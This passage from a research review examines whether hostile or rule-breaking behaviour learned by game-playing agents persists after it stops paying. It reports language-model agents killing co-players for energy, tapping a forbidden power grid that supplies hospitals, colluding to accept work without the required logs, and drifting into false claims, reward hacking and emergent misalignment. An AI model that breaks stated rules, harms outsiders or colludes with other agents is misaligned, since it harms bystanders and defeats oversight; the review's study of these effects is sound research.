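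Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, found a similar problem in a contest based on Melting Pot, with 23 teams and 51 held-out scenarios. They estimated each entry's cooperative abilities with a statistical model, using its scores and the demands of each scenario. The top entries were more likely to score well where no cooperation was needed, and some lower-scoring entries had stronger cooperative abilities. The winner used hand-written rules tailored to particular games. A contest ranking therefore doesn't reliably show which agents would leave a harmless rival alone.

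The passive scenarios could still provide a useful test if researchers entered the existing aggressors as focal agents and counted their shots at the passive players. A player that never paints leaves its share of the walls free whether or not it is removed, so shooting it gains nothing and wastes a little time. An early shot might be a reasonable precaution, because the aggressor can't know that the other player will stay passive. Repeated shots late on, after a passive player has stood still for hundreds of steps, would be much harder to explain as a precaution.

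### Measuring harm to peaceful co-players

A secondary measure proposed in the protocol is the background population's return, which shows whether the focal agents harm others while doing well themselves. The do-nothing players are useless for this measure because they claim no walls, so they earn nothing whether or not anyone shoots them.

One version of Territory has better candidates, background players that claim moderate territories and mostly tolerate their neighbors. Suppose one of them owns 20 dry walls and earns 0.2 points per step. If a focal agent removes that player 800 steps before the episode ends, the player loses about 160 points. The loss is about 40 points when averaged over four such players.

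The average can also hide harm to one player. The victim's walls become unclaimed, so if the other three background players quickly repaint them, the group's total hardly falls even though the victim has lost almost everything. *Melting Pot 2.0* suggests also measuring inequality among background players, which would reveal this harm.

Peaceful competition can also reduce the background players' returns, for example when a focal agent reaches unclaimed walls first. To get a fair estimate of the harm done by attacks, researchers would need to repeat the scenario with a reference agent that claims territory but never fires, then compare the background players' returns with each agent and count removals.

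### Agents that work out whom they are facing

An agent with memory may be able to adjust to a stranger within a single episode. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained such agents on a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated for 100 rounds. Each agent played half of its games against another learner and half against a simple player with fixed probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The researchers drew these probabilities at random and didn't tell the agent which opponent it had.

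The agents learned to infer an opponent's behavior from the game so far and ended up cooperating with other learners. They fell into mutual defection when Weis and colleagues either removed the simple players from training or told each agent what kind of opponent it faced. The result held with ten random seeds, both for a standard learning method and for a new one that plans with a learned model of the game.

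The agents became cooperative by putting pressure on each other, not simply by recognizing friendly partners. An agent that adapts to its opponent is open to extortion, meaning that the opponent can make cooperation the agent's best response while keeping the larger share of the reward. When the researchers froze one adaptive agent and trained a second against it, the second learned to extort the first. They then had two extortionate agents play each other and keep learning, and each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within episodes and then through changes to the weights.

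In that last step, exploitative behavior faded after the co-player changed, which is encouraging, although the payoffs stayed the same. Because training continued, the result doesn't show that frozen agents would stop.

Whether better inference reduces attacks depends on the payoffs. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the best response to a partner that always cooperates is to defect, so an agent on the poor patch that correctly identified a peaceful B would have good reason to tag it. On the rich patch, the same knowledge would be a reason not to tag it.

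Suppose A arrives on the rich patch and treats every probability from 0 to 1 that B will attack as equally likely. After n meetings in which B could have attacked but didn't, A's estimate of the chance of an attack is 1/(n + 2). It starts at 50%, falls to 20% after three peaceful meetings and to about 17% after four, which is below the 20% threshold at which A starts to gain by striking first. But A gets this evidence only if it doesn't strike first. If it tags B at the start of every meeting, it can't find out whether B is peaceful, however good its memory is. Training would have to include situations in which A gained by waiting to see what its rival did.

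### Preparing for a partner's bad behavior

Another way to make agents robust to strangers is to train them against slightly worse versions of their partners. Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, give each agent an imaginary adversary that takes its partner's place during training. The adversary tries to lower the agent's return but pays a penalty for departing from what the real partner does. For an agent with policy x and a partner with policy y, the objective is

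min over p of [ U(x, p) + KL(p, y)/τ ]

where U is the agent's expected return, p is the adversary's policy and KL measures how far p departs from y. The method also adds an entropy bonus, omitted here. A larger τ makes departures cheaper, so the agent has to prepare for worse behavior.

In Tag, one of their tests, two chasers share a reward whenever either catches a runner. The researchers trained chasers in 30 runs with the risk-averse method and 30 with an ordinary policy-gradient method, all against the same fixed runner. They then paired the chasers in every combination, for 100 episodes per pair, and repeated the test with an unfamiliar runner. The ordinary chasers did well in training, although some left much of the chase to their partners. They did much worse with unfamiliar partners or runners. The risk-averse chasers performed slightly worse in training, but their performance dropped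 much less with unfamiliar partners. Adjusting the entropy bonus alone did not make ordinary chasers reliable with new partners.

This result shows that teamwork in a chase can persist when the partner or target changes. It isn't evidence of restraint, because Tag rewards each catch and a chaser that adapts well to strangers is a more effective pursuer.

On the rich patch, if each agent keeps its own apples, this objective has the same drawback as the risk aversion that Ganguly and colleagues analyzed: it makes A readier to strike first. If A can always shoot first and must either attack or hold fire, the formula says to attack once B's chance of attacking exceeds

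(e^(2.5τ) − 1) / (e^(12.5τ) − 1)

This is 20% when τ is close to 0, about 11% when τ is 0.1 and about 6% when τ is 0.2.

When A and B pool their apples, A gains nothing by striking first, however badly it expects B to behave. The method therefore gives A no new reason to attack in this version of the apple patch, which has the kind of shared goal Qu and colleagues designed it for.

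## Language-model agents: what carries over through memory and through training

The agents in the earlier experiments started with random weights and learned to attack inside a single game. A language model starts with weights already trained on vast amounts of human writing, and it can attack a rival in a game it has never played. If it attacks on a map full of food, this may have nothing to do with having benefited from earlier attacks.

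A language-model agent's behavior depends on its prompt, its memory and its weights. The prompt describes the present situation, including the rules, the available actions and what the agent can see. The memory is a record of earlier rounds, which the surrounding software adds to the text the model reads. The weights hold what the model learned in training, and they usually stay fixed during play.

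Suppose a language model plays A and keeps tagging B after the yield rises to 1.2. If a copy with an empty memory also tags B, the current situation is enough to explain the attacks. If that copy leaves B alone, A's record of earlier tags is the likely cause. To find out what training contributes, researchers would compare two copies with empty memories, only one of which had trained on the poor patch.

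### Attacks by models that never trained in the game

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed pairs of language-model agents side by side in a grid world with no food. Each agent had 20 units of energy, lost at least one unit per step and died at zero. It could share energy with the other agent or kill it and take its energy. The prompt described the world and the available actions but set no goal, not even survival.

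GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in 50%. One attacker sent its victim the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." The other five models, including GPT-4.1 and two Claude models, never attacked. One of the Claude models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

When the prompt presented the world as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition, in which case GPT-4o went from five attacks to one. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

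The other agent held the only energy left, so these attacks made sense and aren't evidence of persistence. They do show that a model can attack without having benefited from earlier attacks. In longer runs with food and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o still attacked occasionally but also shared a lot.

Some models do harm even when they have plenty of resources. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) gave four copies of a model the goal of surviving for 13 turns, with each copy using one unit of power per turn. The copies could draw on a shared battery or take 10 units at a time from a power grid. The prompt warned that the grid supplied hospitals and homes, and that using it was forbidden because doing so harmed people.

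In two of the three conditions, every agent began with enough power to last the whole run. Copies of Qwen 2.5 72B still tapped the grid 19.7 times per run in the richest condition, and 31.3 times in the poorest. With four agents and 13 turns, 19.7 is more than a third of all actions. Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly used the grid in any condition. Tapping the grid harms outsiders rather than rivals, and each run started afresh, so no agent moved from scarcity to plenty. But if a model like Qwen attacked on a rich map after a period of scarcity, an experimenter would first have to rule out that it would attack there without the earlier scarcity.

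### How much depends on the wording

The prompt can also change an agent's goal. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), five small models spent energy on all the text they generated and earned it by answering exam questions. An agent that ran out of energy shut down until another agent donated some. One sentence in the prompt told the agents to maximize either their own energy or the group's total.

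In the main experiment, no agent donated anything when the goal was its own energy. When the goal was the group's total energy, one agent spent 29% of its actions on donations, and almost all donations went to the two largest models, which kept running out of energy. In a version where larger models didn't use more energy for the same amount of text, no agent ran out and none donated under either goal.

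Unlike a frozen Gathering policy, then, a language model can read in its prompt that rewards are pooled and act differently at once.

Hansen and colleagues also let agents spend 10 energy to make a question worthless to everyone. Agents did this only four times across all runs, and each time the agent was Qwen3-8B, working to increase its own energy. Because sabotage earned the saboteur nothing, the low number is weak evidence of how often these models would attack when they could gain from it.

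The name of an action can affect a language model's choice more than its payoff does. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models cooperated in nearly every round of a prisoner's dilemma when the actions were labeled "Cooperate" and "Defect", even after the researchers rescaled the payoffs. When the labels were "Circle" and "Square", the same models mixed the two actions. A model might likewise avoid an action because it is called "attack", whatever the action earns, so a test of whether attacking persists should use neutral names.

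The companies that made the models in the grid-world study have since replaced them, and newer models can behave very differently from their predecessors. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 38 classic games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over successive releases, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% among OpenAI's small models, and in Google's Flash series it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%.

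None of those games included attacks, and there is little evidence on violence by newer models. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a single run of another simulation, Emergence World, in which there was extreme violence in a town of ten Grok agents, and the town lost all its members within four days.

### Collusion that outlasted its reward

The clearest test of what memory carries over concerns collusion rather than attacks. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) asked whether two agents that had learned to break a rule together would keep breaking it after the reward ended. The models' weights stayed the same throughout.

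In each episode, two agents, Alice and Bob, each check a Python function for bugs. They exchange messages, then each accepts or rejects the other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept only if it has seen the other's complete log. But the logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters and a message can hold only 200, so an agent that follows the rules has to reject everything.

The reward favors breaking the rule. An agent earns 10 points when its verdict matches whether the other agent's work was correct, and accepting usually earns more. An episode counts as collusive if both agents accept. Each agent keeps a record of all earlier episodes, including the messages, the reasons for each verdict and its own private reflections.

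Cahyono let each pair play until its second collusive episode, saved the record, and continued several new runs from it, each with one thing changed. There were 15 saved records for each of the three models. The table shows how often both agents accepted in the episodes that followed.

| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, the reward continued | 83% | 100% | 100% |
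| Reward stopped, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stopped, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting without the log | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stopped, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New pairs that never had a reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Telling the agents that the prize is gone, without giving them feedback on what they do next, resembles the last step of a devaluation test. DeepSeek and Gemini agents carried on almost as before. One Gemini agent noted that strictness had led to failure, wrote "Now, with no rewards, I'm torn", and then accepted. GPT-6-Luna's rate fell, but in only 8 of 15 records, so the drop could be due to chance. Also deleting the instruction to maximize reward left its rate at 59%.

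Pairs stopped colluding when Cahyono wiped their memories, and new pairs that never had a reward did not collude at all. The collusion therefore persisted because of the record in the agents' memories, though an agent's weights may affect how likely it is to be swayed by such a record.

After the reward ended, collusion was neutral in the sense used for attacks because it neither gained nor lost points, though the agents still had a reason to stop because the rule against it remained. The penalty lowered scores less than it seems to. Accepting correct work earned 10 points and drew a 10-point penalty, for a total of 0, the same as rejecting it. Accepting was worse than rejecting only when the work was faulty, at −10 points instead of +10. The experiment therefore shows that collusion can persist when it is neutral or slightly disadvantageous, but not that these agents would continue at a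 large and visible loss.

Persistence also depended on the task. Cahyono repeated most of the tests with GPT-6-Luna on database searches, using five records. The agents still colluded in 12 of 25 episodes when they didn't know the reward had stopped, but in only 1 of 25 when they did. All the saved records came from pairs that had started colluding within ten rewarded episodes. Pairs that took longer might give up colluding more easily.

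### What in the record keeps the behavior going

To test whether the agents were simply repeating what their records showed them doing, Cahyono cut each record before the first collusive episode, leaving mostly rejections, and changed the rule so that a summary was enough evidence. Agents that were only repeating themselves would have kept rejecting. In their first verdicts, however, the agents accepted in 29 of 30 cases for GPT-6-Luna, 30 of 30 for DeepSeek and 29 of 30 for Gemini.

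This rules out blind copying, at least for GPT-6-Luna and Gemini. (DeepSeek's shortened records held only about two rejections on average, so it had little to copy.) But both the new rule and the reward favored accepting, so the agents had a good reason to change. They have less reason to change when the reward merely stops, and a weaker tendency to repeat past behavior could then be enough to make them continue.

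In another test, Cahyono removed the limit on message length, so Alice could read the full log, and made some of Bob's work faulty. Colluding agents accepted the faulty work in only 0 of 45, 0 of 45 and 2 of 45 cases. They had learned to make do with summaries rather than to accept everything, and they used the full logs once they could get them.

A small experiment with five of GPT-6-Luna's records suggests that memories of rewarded episodes sustain collusion. After the reward stopped, agents that could remember only their last two episodes never colluded again. Agents that could remember their last five colluded in 6 of the next 25 episodes and in none of the 25 after that. Agents with the full record colluded in 18 of 25 episodes in both periods. The five-episode agents stopped as the rewarded episodes dropped out of their memory, although they could still see recent episodes in which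 they had colluded without a reward.

If attacking works the same way, a language model playing A with a short memory would soon stop tagging on the rich patch, because its profitable tags would drop out of the record. With a full record, it might keep tagging much longer. A longer memory would then help an agent notice that conditions have changed, but it would also preserve the evidence for its old behavior.

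Deleting only part of the record did not reliably stop collusion. With the past messages deleted, GPT-6-Luna stopped colluding and Gemini's rate fell to 45%, but DeepSeek's stayed at 100%. With the private reflections deleted, the rates were 66% for GPT-6-Luna, 90% for Gemini and 100% for DeepSeek. An experimenter who wants to test an agent without its memory therefore needs to clear the whole record.

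### A veteran with a new partner

Cahyono also wiped the memory of only one agent in each pair, in effect replacing it with a newcomer. This closely resembles placing one veteran attacker among peaceful agents. Once the reward had stopped, the newcomers never accepted. The veterans, which kept their memory, still accepted in 73% of their verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini.

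The partner's behavior had some influence. With their old partners, GPT-6-Luna veterans had accepted 88% of the time and Gemini veterans 100%. But a veteran could keep breaking the rule without a partner that also broke it. Telling GPT-6-Luna's veterans about the replacement made no difference.

When the reward continued, collusion usually returned. Within five episodes, pairs with a GPT-6-Luna veteran were colluding again in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. New DeepSeek pairs always colluded within five episodes, so a veteran could not speed this up. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer and veteran were different models.

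Cahyono contrasts this with Q-learning agents that set prices. Their collusion breaks down with an unfamiliar rival, because each policy fits the rival it trained with. The lesson in a language model's record, that a summary is good enough, applies to any partner. Similarly, a model that had recorded "tagging rivals leaves more apples" could apply it to rivals it had never met.

The lesson did not spread to other kinds of misconduct, however. When an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna's colluders whether the complete log had arrived, they told the truth in all 60 cases, although the answer lowered their partner's score. When their partner had said that its work might be wrong, they accepted the work in only 2 of 27 cases.

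Cahyono's attempts to repeat the study in simulated markets failed because the test could not separate persistent collusion from what the models would have done anyway. In one market, new agents opened with even higher prices than the colluding agents, so the models had no competitive behavior to return to. An experiment on attacking would have the same problem unless it used a model that leaves rivals alone on the rich map when its memory is empty. The grid-world and power-grid studies show that researchers can't assume a model will do this.

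### Records that change an agent's behavior

Language models can also abandon an old strategy quickly. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, models detected a change in their opponent's strategy within a few rounds and adjusted their own, but they adapted less well than people to changes in the environment.

The two results may differ because of what the agents could see. After an opponent changes strategy, the new results appear in the record every round, whereas after a reward stops, the record just contains less information. On the rich patch, a record of apple counts would show what A got from tagging but not what it could have earned by leaving B alone, so a language model could face the same obstacle there as a Q-learner that never tries foraging.

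The way a record describes past harm can also affect later behavior. Mohammadi and Yavari gave some agents a message expressing guilt each time they tapped the forbidden grid. In the poorest condition, this reduced Qwen 2.5 72B's taps from 31.3 to 6.9 per run. When the agents also stored these messages in memory, the number fell to 3.9. Placing the same instructions in the prompt from the start reduced it only to 20.8, and some of those agents planned to tap the grid and make amends later.

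A record of hostile play can also affect a model's answers outside the game. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had models answer personality questionnaires before and after five-round, three-player games. After games that included a player instructed to win by any means, Llama 3.3 70B's score for Machiavellianism, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.36 and DeepSeek V3.2's by 0.25. When all three players had the same neutral instructions, Llama's score rose by 0.06, which was not statistically significant, and DeepSeek's by 0.14.

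Other models did not follow this pattern. Qwen 2.5 72B's score fell slightly, and the score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b hardly changed. The scores are also based on answers to questions, and a model that agrees with more ruthless statements may not attack more often in its next game.

Surprisingly, repeating the original instructions during play made matters worse, with increases of 0.45 for Llama and 0.38 for DeepSeek. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the instructions not mentioning the models' cooperative tendencies. A simpler reason may be that the instructions began by telling the model it was a competitive game player. When the researchers added statements about the model's own cooperative traits, the increases nearly disappeared. But they took these statements from the same set of questionnaires they used to measure the result, which may have exaggerated the improvement.

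### What training leaves in the weights

Clearing an agent's memory doesn't change its weights, so anything it learned through training remains. Affonso's games show how much models can differ when a behavior stops benefiting them. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns 0. In the last round, cooperating earns 1 or 2 points less than defecting, and there are no later rounds in which to make up the loss.

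Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the final round of such games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine, then never in round ten. Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but says they may just not reason backwards from the end of the game. Either way, peaceful behavior continued in many cases after it had begun to lower the model's own score. Hostile behavior might persist in the same way, but these results can't show which part of training would be responsible.

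Training a language model to compete can produce misconduct that is not itself rewarded. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and a simulated audience of 20 people chose between them. They then trained the model on the more popular version. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the audience members thought.

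Another language model checked the texts for problems such as false product claims and disinformation. El and Zou counted increases in 9 of 10 combinations of model and problem. The share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% with the second method. The exception was disinformation in Llama's posts, which fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

False claims resemble attacks in Gathering because the training rewarded winning and did not directly reward lying. But they didn't always help much. After training with the first method, Qwen's sales pitches beat the untrained model's only 0.08 percentage points more often than an even split, yet the share with false claims rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. Training on winning texts may therefore strengthen habits that contribute little to winning.

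The tests used new products, candidates and stories, but always in the same kind of contest, so they can't show whether the misconduct would persist once the models had nobody to compete with. Researchers could test this by asking both the trained and original models for plain product descriptions, with no audience to win over, and comparing how many false claims they make.

### Cooperation that carried over to another game

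One study did test whether training in one game affects behavior in another, but it trained agents to cooperate. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a game in which two teams of five each discuss and vote on whether to cooperate with the other team. They trained Qwen3-14B on arguments for cooperation written by a larger model. When all five members of a team had this training, the team cooperated in 95.6% of rounds, compared with 24.8% for untrained teams. Training on general reasoning examples instead raised the rate to only 31%.

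The researchers then placed 100 trained agents in Sugarscape, a survival simulation in which each agent needs both sugar and spice and can trade with its neighbors. The prompt gave the agents a selfish outlook that placed little value on trust or fairness. The trained agents still completed 91.5% of their trades, while untrained agents with the same prompt completed 21.6%. Of the trained agents, 85% lived to old age instead of starving, compared with 13% of the untrained agents.

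A behavior learned in one game can therefore carry over to a quite different one through the model's weights, even when it goes against the prompt. But cooperation was useful in Sugarscape because the agents needed to trade to survive. The result doesn't show that they would have kept cooperating if it had harmed them.

The training was also unusually likely to produce behavior that ignores payoffs. Hsing and colleagues kept only examples in which the model argued for cooperation on principle, whatever the other team did, and discarded those in which it reasoned from retaliation or results. An agent that learns to attack because attacks bring food would see the results of its actions throughout training, so it might learn a rule that depends more on circumstances.

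The same method can also train an agent to argue for defection, and one such agent reduced cooperation among untrained Llama agents from 62% to 13%. Hsing and colleagues did not report testing that agent in Sugarscape, which would have come closer to showing whether hostile training carries over.

The researchers tested what happened after the cooperative agents left. In teams with three of them, cooperation fell from 100% to 82.5% when untrained agents took their places, still far above the 24.8% in teams that had never included one. The later rounds still included a history of earlier results, so this may be another effect of memory. The researchers suggest testing this by starting a new game with the same agents.

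### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model in one kind of misconduct may also lead it to others, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the main results. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model to write insecure computer code made it behave badly on unrelated questions, while similar training without the harmful element did not. In the same year, Taylor and colleagues found that models that had learned to cheat on harmless tasks (reward hacking) also misbehaved elsewhere. If training in combat had such an effect, an agent might do harm even where it had no rivals to attack.

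Rao and colleagues doubt that the effect is as robust as it appears. They trained Qwen2.5-14B in turn on risky and safe financial advice, and tested it during training with eight harmless questions. Training on risky advice made it give harmful answers to these questions, as in earlier work. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to stop the harmful answers, and further risky advice no longer had much effect.

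But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched their lengths, the rapid cure largely disappeared, and risky advice could make the model misbehave again. Rao and colleagues conclude that superficial features of the training examples can strongly affect how misconduct spreads and how fast it fades. They mainly used one model and one set of examples, so their results don't refute the earlier findings. But the results suggest that if a few peaceful examples appear to cure a combat-trained model, researchers should check whether those examples differ from the combat ones in some irrelevant way, such as length.

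### A direct test for language models

A brief search found no study that trains a language model in combat or zero-sum games, where one player's gain is another's loss, and then tests it in cooperative ones, though one may exist. The experiment would not be hard to design, because the studies above already include most of what it needs.

Researchers would choose a model that leaves rivals alone on a rich map when its memory is empty. They would train one copy on a poor map, rewarding it only for food, until it attacked reliably. They would train a second copy for the same length of time on a poor map where attacks had no effect, to show what the extra training does by itself. Each copy would then play on the rich map twice, once with an empty memory and once with a record of thirty profitable attacks from the poor map. The prompt would be the same each time, and the actions would have neutral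 names.

| | Empty memory | Record of profitable attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Copy trained where attacks had no effect | Baseline | Effect of the record |
| Copy trained where attacks paid | Effect of combat training | Effect of both together |

If only the copies with the record attacked, clearing the memory should stop them. If the combat-trained copy attacked with an empty memory, the behavior would be in its weights, and researchers would have to retrain it. The effects could also combine. A short record might make only the combat-trained copy attack, so the researchers should also vary the length of the record.
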